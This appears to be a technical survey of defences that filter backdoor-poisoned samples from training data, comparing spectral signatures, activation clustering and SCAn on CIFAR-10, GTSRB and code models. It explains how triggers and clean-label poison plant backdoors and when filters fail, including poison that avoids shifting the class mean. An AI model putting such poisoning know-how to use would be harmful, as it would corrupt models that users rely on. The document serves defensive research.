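# Filtering poisoned training samples to prevent backdoors: one-shot and iterative methods and how they fail

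## How backdoor poisoning works and how a filter is judged

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. One way to plant a backdoor is to slip altered samples into the training data, which is called backdoor poisoning. The most direct defense is filtering, which means finding the altered samples, removing them and training on the rest.

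*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors to deep-learning research with a classifier of US street signs that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a special sticker was on them. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The usual check on a new model, measuring its accuracy on held-out data, does not detect a backdoor because the held-out data contain no triggers.

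### Who controls what

In *BadNets*, the attacker also trained the model for the victim and could have set its weights by hand. Filtering deals with a weaker attacker. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where a user adopts a third-party dataset. The attacker can change only the data, while the user controls the data, the training and the finished model.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, give what has become the standard version of this threat model. The attacker may alter up to half of the training set and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and possibly the defence, but cannot interfere after handing over the data. The defender may inspect the data, train as many models on it as the budget allows, and delete any of it. Many filters also need a clean reference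 set, a small collection of samples the defender knows are free of poison, such as photographs they took and labelled themselves.

An attacker could realistically poison data gathered from the web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that someone could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large set of captioned images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

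### A worked example

Most of the evidence on filters comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images (5,000 in each of ten classes) and 10,000 test images. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) ran a simple attack on it in the style of *BadNets*. They took 250 pictures of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right corner grey, labelled the pictures "bird" and added them to the training set. "Bird" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive.

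A network trained on this mixture classified 92.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. When test images of planes carried the grey pixel, the poisoned network classified 74.2% of them as birds, compared with 1.2% for the clean network. With 500 poisoned images instead of 250, the poisoned network's error rate on these planes rose to 89.8%.

Tran and colleagues call 250 poisoned images a poison rate of 5% because they divide by the 5,000 bird images in the target class. As a share of the whole training set, the rate is about 0.5%. Papers use both denominators, often without drawing attention to the choice. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, also divide by the size of the target class, whereas Qi and colleagues and Li and colleagues divide by the size of the whole set.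 A filter reported to work at 5% poison on CIFAR-10 may therefore have been tested with either 250 poisoned images or 2,500.

The gap between the two bases grows with the number of classes. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, note that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an attacker who alters every image of one class has still poisoned only 1% of the set. The careful course is to give both numbers, as *Narcissus* (2022) does for an attack that needs 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. (For language models the absolute count of poisoned documents may be more informative than either share.)

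### Mislabelled and clean-label poison

The marked planes are easy to spot because anyone who looks at them sees planes labelled as birds. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) addresses this problem with poison whose labels look right, now known as clean-label poison. The attacker alters only pictures of real birds and keeps the label "bird". Stamping the mark on them is not enough, because a network can recognise a bird without the mark and is unlikely to learn to rely on it. Clean-label attacks therefore also change the picture slightly to make its ordinary content harder to classify, so that the network relies more on the mark.

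Human inspectors often miss poisoned samples that have altered features but correct labels. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators looked at samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of this kind of poison. Correct labels also make automatic filtering harder, because a mismatch between image and label is one of the easiest signs of poison to compute. Yet Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against mislabelled poison.

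### From scores to a cleaned training set

Nearly all the filters in the literature share one sequence of steps.

1. Train a scoring model, usually on the suspect data exactly as they arrived.
2. Run every training sample through it and compute a score for how suspicious the sample looks.
3. Remove the samples with the worst scores, up to a removal budget or a threshold.
4. Train the final model on the remainder, starting from random weights.

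Step 4 trains a new model from scratch because the scoring model has usually learned the backdoor already, and deleting samples from the dataset does not change its weights. The new model can also have a different design, and Qi and colleagues point out that one can clean a dataset with a small network and then train a larger one. The sequence does not require labels. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes the same steps in PatchSearch, a filter for models that learn from unlabelled images.

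Filters differ mainly in step 2, and two quantities are often used to compute the score. One is the representation, the vector of internal activations that the network computes for an input. A classifier $f$ splits into a feature extractor $h$ and a last linear layer $l$, so that $f(x) = l(h(x))$, and $h(x)$ is the representation. In ResNet-18, a common small image network, it is a list of 512 numbers. If the network relies on the grey pixel to call a plane a bird, the pixel should affect those numbers, and the representations of the marked planes may lie apart from those of the real birds. The assumption that they do is called latent separability, and later attacks test it.

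The other raw material is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits a sample's given label. For a classifier it is normally

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label $y$. A bird to which the model gives a 90% chance of being a bird has a loss of about 0.1; a marked plane to which it gives a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6. Shen and Sanghavi observed that models fit clean samples sooner than bad ones, so that a high loss early in training is a warning sign. The timing is delicate, since a network that has finished learning the trigger fits the marked planes very well.

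### One-shot and iterative filtering

A one-shot filter goes through the four steps once. An iterative filter goes back to step 1 and trains a new scoring model on whatever the last round kept. Write $D$ for the full training set, $A$ for the training procedure and $K_t$ for the samples kept after $t$ rounds, with $K_0 = D$. Each round computes

$$\theta_t = A(K_t), \qquad K_{t+1} = \text{select}(D;\ \theta_t),$$

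where $\theta_t$ is the scoring model and "select" keeps the samples that pass under its scores. One-shot filtering stops at $K_1$ and trains the final model on it. Both kinds of filter end with a retraining, so retraining alone does not make a method iterative. What counts is whether a model trained on filtered data does any further scoring.

Shen and Sanghavi's method is a simple iterative filter. In each round it keeps a fixed fraction of samples with the lowest loss, retrains on them and scores again. It always selects from all of $D$, so a clean image discarded in one round can return in the next. Other iterative filters select only from the samples kept in the previous round, or keep the suspicious samples instead, to concentrate the poison.

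Filtering is repeated because a model trained on cleaner data should score samples more accurately. If the first round removes most of the marked planes, the second scoring model is less likely to learn the grey pixel, and the remaining planes should fit their labels worse. Repetition can also make filtering worse. If the first round removes unusual clean birds and keeps the planes, the second model trains on worse data than the raw set. Each round also requires another training run.

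### Four measures

Two measures describe the act of filtering. If $P$ is the set of poisoned samples, $C$ the set of clean ones and $R$ the set that the filter removes, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{|R \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Qi and colleagues define the filter's task as getting the highest possible recall while keeping the false positive rate under a fixed limit.

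The other two measures describe the final model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the attacker's chosen label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. Researchers normally exclude images of the target class from the attack success rate, because the attacker's label is correct for those images. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude them. Taken literally, it would give a flawless model an attack success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10.

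Even with the exclusion, an attack success rate of zero is not always the right goal, because a network with no backdoor can also score above zero. In one of the 2018 experiments by Tran and colleagues, with "cat" as the target class, the rate was 8.3% after filtering and 8.0% for a network trained without poison.

A filter that improves one of the four numbers does not necessarily improve the others. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the two standard benchmarks in this field. GTSRB contains photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. The "Blend" attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. "Gradient matching", which is closely related to backdoor poisoning, makes the model misclassify one chosen test image and needs no trigger.

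| Filter and attack | Source | Recall | False positive rate | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, 250 marked planes, CIFAR-10 | Tran and colleagues | 77% | no figure | 74.2% → 2.0% | 92.3% → 92.6% |
| Spectral signatures, Blend, GTSRB | Qi and colleagues | 93.7% | 38.4% | 98.2% → 72.9% | 96.5% → 94.2% |
| SAGE, gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Han and colleagues | 96% | 0.8% | 95% → 5% | 94.9% → 89.9% |
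| EPIC, gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Han and colleagues | 12% | 41% | 95% → 5% | 94.9% → 87.9% |

The first two rows show results for the same filter. On the marked planes, it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still collapsed. On the road signs, it caught a much larger share of the poisoned images, but the attack mostly survived, though the result varied considerably over three runs. Some attacks need fewer poisoned samples than others, so recall is not a substitute for measuring the attack success rate after retraining.

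The last two rows show the opposite. SAGE and EPIC both reduced the attack success rate to 5%, which in this experiment means one success in twenty trials, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC removed about 20,000, or two fifths of the training set. The attack success rate alone doesn't reveal this difference. A more extreme example in the same paper is FLARE, a filter that cut the success of the *Narcissus* attack from 91% to under 5% but left a model with 54% clean accuracy.

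The term "false-positive rate" can also mislead. Han and colleagues use it for the share of *removed* images that were clean, which is 46% for SAGE in the table. The same result is 0.8% under the definition above, which measures against all the clean images.

A filter should also be tested on clean data, since a defender rarely knows whether a dataset is poisoned. When Qi and colleagues ran the spectral filter on clean data, it removed 15% of CIFAR-10 and 39% of GTSRB, which lowered accuracy by two to three points. Such tests are uncommon. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model, and that fewer than half report clean accuracy. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the far larger ImageNet-1K, so a good score on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence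 of how a defence will perform on large datasets.

### Defences that do not filter

Filtering needs the training data, but the defender often has only the finished model. In that case, repair methods try to remove the backdoor from the weights. Fine-pruning, an example in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that they carry the backdoor. Run-time screening instead checks each input as it arrives, without changing the data or the weights. In *ODPure* (2026), which protects object detectors, the defender has only the current image and the detector's output, not the training data or the model's internals.

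These methods also address attacks that a filter cannot stop. Abbasi and colleagues point out that an attacker who edits the weights of a published model may leave no trace in any training set. When the training data is poisoned and the defender has access to it, filtering has the advantage of acting before the final model learns from it.

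## Spectral signatures: removing outliers along one direction

The filter that caught 193 of the 250 marked planes scores each image by how far its representation lies along one direction. Tran and colleagues published it in 2018, and it remains a standard baseline for new attacks and defences. They call the trace left by the poison a spectral signature because it shows up in the spectrum (the eigenvalues) of the representations' covariance matrix.

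### The algorithm

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then processes each class separately. For a given class, $h_1, \dots, h_n$ denote the network's representations of the $n$ images with that label.

1. Compute the mean representation $\bar h$ and subtract it from every $h_i$.
2. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$. This is the unit vector along which the representations of the class vary most.
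3. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the mean along $v$.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks the data may contain.

After the last class, the defender retrains once on what is left, so this is a one-shot filter.

The score has to be squared, or made positive in some other way, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid singular vectors and the poison may lie on either side of the mean. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data, also uses the projection onto $v$. Its formula omits the square, and it flags scores far above the average instead of removing a fixed number.

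The factor of 1.5 allows for clean images that rank above some of the poisoned ones. If the defender assumes at most 250 poisoned images, the algorithm removes 375 images per class. In the bird class, which holds 5,000 birds and 250 marked planes, a perfect ranking would remove all the planes and 125 birds. Because the defender does not know the target class, the algorithm also removes 375 images from each of the other nine classes, and it would remove just as many if the data were clean.

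### Why the poison can dominate one direction

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned. The clean representations have mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$, and the gap between the means is $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$. The mean of the whole class is then

$$\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W,$$

which lies $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poisoned mean. Around $\mu_F$, the clean samples have second moment $\Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ and the poisoned ones $\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Weighting the two by their shares gives the covariance of the class:

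$$\Sigma_F = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, the average of $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ weighted by the same shares, describes the variation within the groups. The last term is nonzero only because the groups have different means, and all of its variance lies along $\Delta$. If this term is large enough, the direction of greatest variance $v$ points nearly along $\Delta$.

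The scores then separate the two groups because the poisoned samples are a minority. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the class mean is 19 times further from the centre of the poisoned samples than from the centre of the clean ones. The score is the square of this distance, so it is 361 times as large at the poisoned centre as at the clean centre.

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how to estimate quantities from partly corrupted data. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives a filter that computes the covariance of the data and checks for an eigenvalue larger than clean data should produce. If it finds one, it uses the matching eigenvector to remove outliers. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes repeating such a filter until no eigenvalue is too large.

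That stopping test requires an estimate of how much clean data varies. The 2016 filter assumes a variance of one in every direction, but nobody knows the natural covariance of a network's representations of birds. Tran and colleagues' version has no such test. It runs once and relies on an assumed amount of poison, so it cannot show that a class looks clean.

### How large the gap must be

Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Suppose that neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and that $\varepsilon < 1/2$. If

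$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold along $v$ separates the groups, with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples beyond it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples short of it. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the means must be $\sqrt{120}\,\sigma$ apart, or about $11\sigma$. At 1% they must be about $24.5\sigma$ apart.

The $1/\varepsilon$ in this condition matters more than the 6. Poison is detectable because it adds variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along $\Delta$, which shrinks as the number of poisoned samples falls. With a gap of $11\sigma$, poison at 5% adds about $5.7\sigma^2$, well above the natural variance of at most $\sigma^2$. Poison at 1% with the same gap adds only $1.2\sigma^2$, so $v$ may point in a different direction. An attacker who can plant a backdoor with fewer samples is therefore harder to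 detect.

The constants are less reliable. Tran and colleagues call them "somewhat arbitrary", and the two intermediate lemmas in the printed proof, combined as stated, allow the filter to miss a fraction $5.8\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples instead of $\varepsilon$. The definition of separation also allows nearly as many clean samples as poisoned ones past the threshold. To be certain of removing everything past it, a defender would have to remove close to twice as many samples as were poisoned, so the factor of 1.5 does not come from the theory.

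The lemma also describes whole distributions, not finite samples. A finite-sample version in the appendix needs a larger gap, with 10 in place of 6, and on the order of $d \log n / \varepsilon$ samples, where $d$ is the length of the representation. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a later defence, uses 4,096 numbers per image in a network modelled on Tran and colleagues'. With representations of that length and 5% poison, the requirement is about 700,000 samples before constants, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class. The lemma therefore explains why the filter can work but gives no guarantee for the experiments.

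### What the poison did to the representations

Tran and colleagues published measurements for two attacks, one with planes labelled as birds and the other with cars labelled as cats. These measurements let us compare the theory with a real network.

| Class | Shift in class mean | Largest singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | – | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked planes | 6.2 | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
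| Cats only | – | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and marked cars | 7.3 | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the poison added a new largest singular value, and the existing values each moved down one rank and changed little. For the birds, 1,194 became 1,207 and 1,116 became 1,130. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (2026) describes the same pattern in theory. It proves that when part of a large dataset has a shifted mean, the shift produces its own large eigenvalues, which are asymptotically independent of those from natural variation.

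The measurements also show that the filter can work when the gap is smaller than the lemma requires. They match the version of the attack with 500 poisoned images, a share of one in eleven. At that share, a shift of 6.2 in the class mean implies a gap of about 68 between planes and birds. The birds' largest singular value corresponds to a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 17 along their most variable direction. The gap is thus about $4\sigma$, half of the $8.1\sigma$ that the lemma requires at this share. For the cars, the gap is $5.6\sigma$. Yet the filter removed nearly all the poison in both cases.

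Simpler scores did worse. Tran and colleagues plotted the lengths of the representations and found substantial overlap between clean and poisoned images. In the table's source data, the planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 but changed the length of that mean by only 0.1, which may explain the overlap. Projecting the representations onto a random direction did not separate the groups either.

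### The 2018 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested 18 attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. The triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes. The filter used representations from the second-to-last residual unit because filtering there removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender could not compare layers this way without already knowing which images were poisoned.

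| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Same test, network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
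| Ships as frogs | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horses as deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horses as deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Across all 36 runs, the attack success rate after filtering was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%. Results were similar on VGG, another image network design, where filtering left at most 23 of 500 poisoned images.

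The filter's recall was lowest against the attack with 250 marked planes. With a budget of 375, it removed 193 planes and 182 real birds. The 57 planes that stayed made up 1.2% of the remaining class, and the new network hardly learned the trigger from them. This fits Hayase and colleagues' finding that a similar one-pixel attack stops working at around 64 poisoned images.

In robust statistics, Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an estimator need not remove every outlier, only the "consequential" ones that together move the estimate. Similarly, a backdoor filter only has to reduce the poison below the amount the attack needs. That amount depends on the trigger, and 57 leftover images could be enough for a stronger one.

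Later results with this filter were less consistent. Hayase and colleagues reran it on a similar ResNet with trucks labelled as deer. The filter cut attack success from 94.2% to 0.4% with 500 poisoned images, but only from 89.0% to 88.0% with 250. Their own method prevents this failure.

### What has to be true of the data

The filter depends on four assumptions: the network has learned the backdoor, the poison shifts the mean of its class, that shift outweighs natural variation, and the defender knows roughly how much poison there is.

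The method depends on the network having learned the backdoor. When Tran and colleagues applied the same algorithm directly to the pixels, the poison did not stand out. It still did not when they switched off data augmentation, which flips and moves the training images, so that the trigger always stayed in one place. A grey pixel changes 3 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and ordinary pictures of birds differ from one another far more than that. Training strengthens features that predict the label, and since the pixel predicts "bird" very well, its effect on the representation can become large.

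If this explanation is right, the filter should work best against backdoors that the network has learned thoroughly. The 2018 results fit this prediction. Among the attacks with 250 poisoned images, the filter removed all the poison from the six that succeeded more than 98% of the time. It left 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1 poisoned images in the six that succeeded less than 90% of the time. Tran and colleagues also repeated their experiments with new random triggers, but they report the outcome only for runs in which the attack reached about 90% success. The experiments therefore give little evidence about backdoors that work half the time, which would still be a serious problem.

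An informed attacker would try to break the second assumption, a shift in the mean. If the poisoned and clean samples have the same mean representation, then $\Delta = 0$ and the extra term in the covariance vanishes, however much poison there is. Two conference reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues objected that the experiments included no attacker who tried to evade the defence.

Reviewers also worried about classes that contain natural subgroups, such as a "mammals" class with bears, dogs and cats. The concern is reasonable because the covariance formula applies to any two groups, not only to clean and poisoned samples. Two equal subgroups whose means are $\delta$ apart add variance of $\tfrac14\delta^2$, whereas 5% poison adds about $0.0475\,\|\Delta\|^2$. The subgroups therefore produce the same variance when their means are only 44% as far apart as the clean and poisoned means.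 If $v$ follows the natural split rather than the poison, the filter removes the most extreme clean images.

In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested this by merging the cat and dog classes into a single class, "pets", and adding marked cars with that label. The attack succeeded on 89.8% to 99.7% of triggered images before filtering and on at most 0.3% afterwards, and the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. In the reverse attack, with marked pets labelled as cars, at most six poisoned images remained after filtering.

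The result is encouraging but narrow, because cats and dogs look alike and training a network to give them the same label does little to keep their representations apart. The authors replied to one reviewer that the dog class is itself varied. The reviewer remained unconvinced, arguing that breeds form a spectrum between Great Danes and chihuahuas, so a varied class need not contain distinct subgroups. A class of very different things, such as a "vehicles" class containing ships and motorcycles, would be a harder test.

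### Too little poison, too much, or an unknown amount

The removal rule requires an estimate of how much poison to expect, which defenders rarely know. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to assume this knowledge. They studied models that summarize computer code. Researchers in this field usually score samples along the top ten singular vectors instead of one and keep the factor of 1.5. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues compared these defaults with 27 other settings against three kinds of trigger, at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set.

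Other settings worked better than the defaults in six of the nine cases, and in five of those they lowered the attack success rate. The largest difference was for a trigger made of randomly generated dead code at a 5% poison rate, where attack success was 100% with the default settings and 4.3% with the best ones. However, Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model and attacking it with the real trigger, which a defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot do. The gains are therefore an upper limit on what tuning could achieve.

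One pattern in their results agrees with the $1/\varepsilon$ condition. At a 1% poison rate, attack success after filtering averaged 10.8% when the filter used ten or more singular vectors and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. A small amount of poison adds little variance, so its direction ranks below several natural ones, and a filter that uses only the first few directions misses it. At 5% and 10%, the two groups of settings performed about equally badly, with average attack success between 76% and 92%.

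Too much poison can also make the filter fail. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the 2018 score on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger and poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. All the poison went into one class, where it made up 9%, 33% and 50% of the images. As the poison rate rose, the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time at the highest rate.

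Part of this decline arises because Tamang converts each score to a rank within its class before pooling the classes. When poison fills half of a class, even a perfect filter must give some of it middling ranks. The best possible values are therefore about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The filter came close to the first two, so it failed badly only at the highest rate.

Tamang does not explain the collapse, but it follows from the algebra of the method. When half of a class is poisoned, the class mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned centres. The two groups are then equally far from the mean and differ only in which side they are on, which squaring the distances removes. The direction $v$ may therefore separate the groups perfectly even though the score does not. This is why the lemma requires $\varepsilon < 1/2$. On a dataset with ten equal classes, an attacker reaches that limit by poisoning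 10% of the images, a rate that many papers routinely test.

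## Clustering and whitening: finding poison the main direction misses

Unlike the spectral filter, a clustering algorithm can separate two groups of equal size, because it sorts samples into groups instead of measuring how far each one lies from the centre. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) built a filter on this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. However, both clustering and the spectral filter tend to follow the directions in which the representations vary most, so they can miss poison that lies along a different one. Two later filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, rescale the representations so that the ordinary variation of clean data no longer dominates.

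### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues reasoned that a network gives a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label for different reasons. In the stop sign, it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker, so its activations should differ from those for a real speed-limit sign. Their filter has five steps.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample.
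2. Take one class at a time and compress its activations to ten numbers per sample with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that vary independently of one another.
3. Divide the class into two clusters with 2-means, an algorithm that places two centres so as to minimise the total squared distance from each sample to the nearer centre.
4. Decide which of the clusters, if any, is poisoned.
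5. Remove that cluster and retrain.

Step 4 is the difficult one because 2-means splits every class into two clusters, even the clean ones. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The one that needs the least computation compares cluster sizes, since a clean class should split roughly in half and a poisoned class should split into a large clean part and a small poisoned part. In their experiments, though, a clean class of handwritten digits split 30/70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71.

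Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples lie to their own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.

The most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. A network that has never seen the marked stop signs should classify them as stop signs. If the network assigns $l$ samples their given label and $p$ samples the most common other label, the cluster counts as poisoned when $l/p < 1$. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test requires an extra training run, and it turns activation clustering into a short iterative filter because it evaluates the cluster with a model trained on filtered data.

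The clustering worked almost perfectly in these experiments. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, it put 99.97% of samples in the right group, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on a set of road signs or on film reviews. It was still 99.9% accurate when they made a more varied class by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. They attribute this to the network having to distinguish a 4 from a 7 but not a 7 from an 8.

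All of these tests used a lot of poison, between about 10% and 33% of the target class. Later tests with other amounts exposed problems in the clustering and the choice of cluster.

Tamang used the size test and flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of the class. On CIFAR-10, recall was 91.6% with 1% of the whole training set poisoned and 96.0% with 5%. With 10% poisoned, poison made up half of the target class, and recall was zero in all five runs because neither cluster was small enough to flag. The clusters may still have separated the poison perfectly, but Tamang did not check. On clean data, the same rule flagged about 3% of all images in two of five runs and none in the other three. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of backdoors in malware detectors, found that the 35% rule would mark the entire malware class as poisoned, although it contained no poison.

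Hayase and colleagues told the filter which of the two clusters contained more poison, so it didn't have to choose. They then removed samples at random from that cluster, over many runs of the algorithm. In a CIFAR-10 class with 250 one-pixel poisoned images, 375 removals caught only 54 of them. Random removal from the whole class would have caught about 18, so the clusters contained some information about the poison, but not much. This version used principal components instead of ICA. Chen and colleagues had found ICA more effective, so their original method might have done somewhat better.

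### Why the largest variation can be the wrong place to look

A two-dimensional example shows how both filters can miss poison that is easy to separate along another direction. Suppose the clean representations of a class form a Gaussian cloud centred on zero, with variance 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The poisoned samples make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but their centre is 6 units up the second axis. The two centres are six standard deviations apart along that axis, so a threshold halfway between them would misclassify only about one sample in 700.

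The poison raises the variance along the second axis to

$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 6^2 = 2.71.$$

The variance along the first axis is still 25, so the spectral filter picks that axis. Clean and poisoned samples have the same distribution along it, so the filter is no more likely to remove a poisoned sample than a clean one.

2-means fails in the same way. Splitting the cloud in half across its long axis lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre by about 15.9, while splitting off the poison lowers it by only 1.71. So the algorithm returns two clusters of about equal size, each with about half of the poison.

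Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that the clean samples have variance 1 in every direction. Here it divides the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances of the whole class become 1 and 2.71, and the direction of greatest variance is now the one that separates the poison from the clean samples.

The rescaling has to use the covariance of the *clean* samples. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class makes both variances exactly 1, so no direction stands out. The poisoned samples would still lie unusually far from the mean, but this signal is weaker and becomes harder to detect as dimensions are added. In the example, whitening with the clean covariance puts the poisoned centre at a squared distance of 36 from the clean one, while whitening with the whole-class covariance puts it at only 12 from the class mean. With 60 dimensions instead of two,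 the squared length of a clean Gaussian sample varies by about 11 from sample to sample, enough to hide a difference of 12 but not one of 36.

A defender who doesn't know which samples are clean therefore needs another way to learn how clean samples vary. SCAn gets this information from a clean reference set, and SPECTRE estimates it from the poisoned data.

### SCAn: one group or two?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), described in *Demon in the Variant*, after finding an attack that defeated activation clustering. The attack's trigger works only on images from one chosen class, so the network has to use the image's ordinary content together with the trigger, and the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones.

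SCAn treats each representation as the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ depends only on the class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is variation within the class. In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would stand for the person and $\varepsilon$ for pose, lighting and expression. The central assumption is that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class, so that clean images from all the classes together show how each class should vary. This is plausible for faces and road signs, which change with the camera and the light in similar ways. It is less obvious for CIFAR-10, where birds and trucks vary for different reasons.

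SCAn estimates the covariance $S_\varepsilon$ of this variation from the clean reference set. It then fits two descriptions to each class in the suspect data: a single group with mean $\mu_t$, and two groups with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Both use the covariance $S_\varepsilon$. To fit the two groups, it assigns samples to them at random, estimates the means, reassigns each sample according to its position along

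$$v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Multiplying by $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ has the same purpose as whitening, since it gives less weight to directions in which clean samples vary a lot.

A likelihood-ratio test then measures how much better the two-group description fits:

$$J_t = \sum_{r} \left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\right],$$

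where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the group to which $r$ belongs. Two groups nearly always fit better than one, even in a clean class, so SCAn compares classes with one another. It flags a class if its $J_t$ differs from the median by more than about 7.4 times the typical deviation (the median absolute deviation, scaled to match a standard deviation). The size of the groups plays no part in this decision, so SCAn avoids the weakness of the 35% rule.

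Tang and colleagues compared SCAn and activation clustering on more than a thousand backdoored road-sign classifiers. For ordinary triggers, both found 95% of the poisoned classes without a false alarm. For the attack limited to one source class, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes at the same 95% detection rate, while SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rates were 21.1% for activation clustering and 0% for SCAn.

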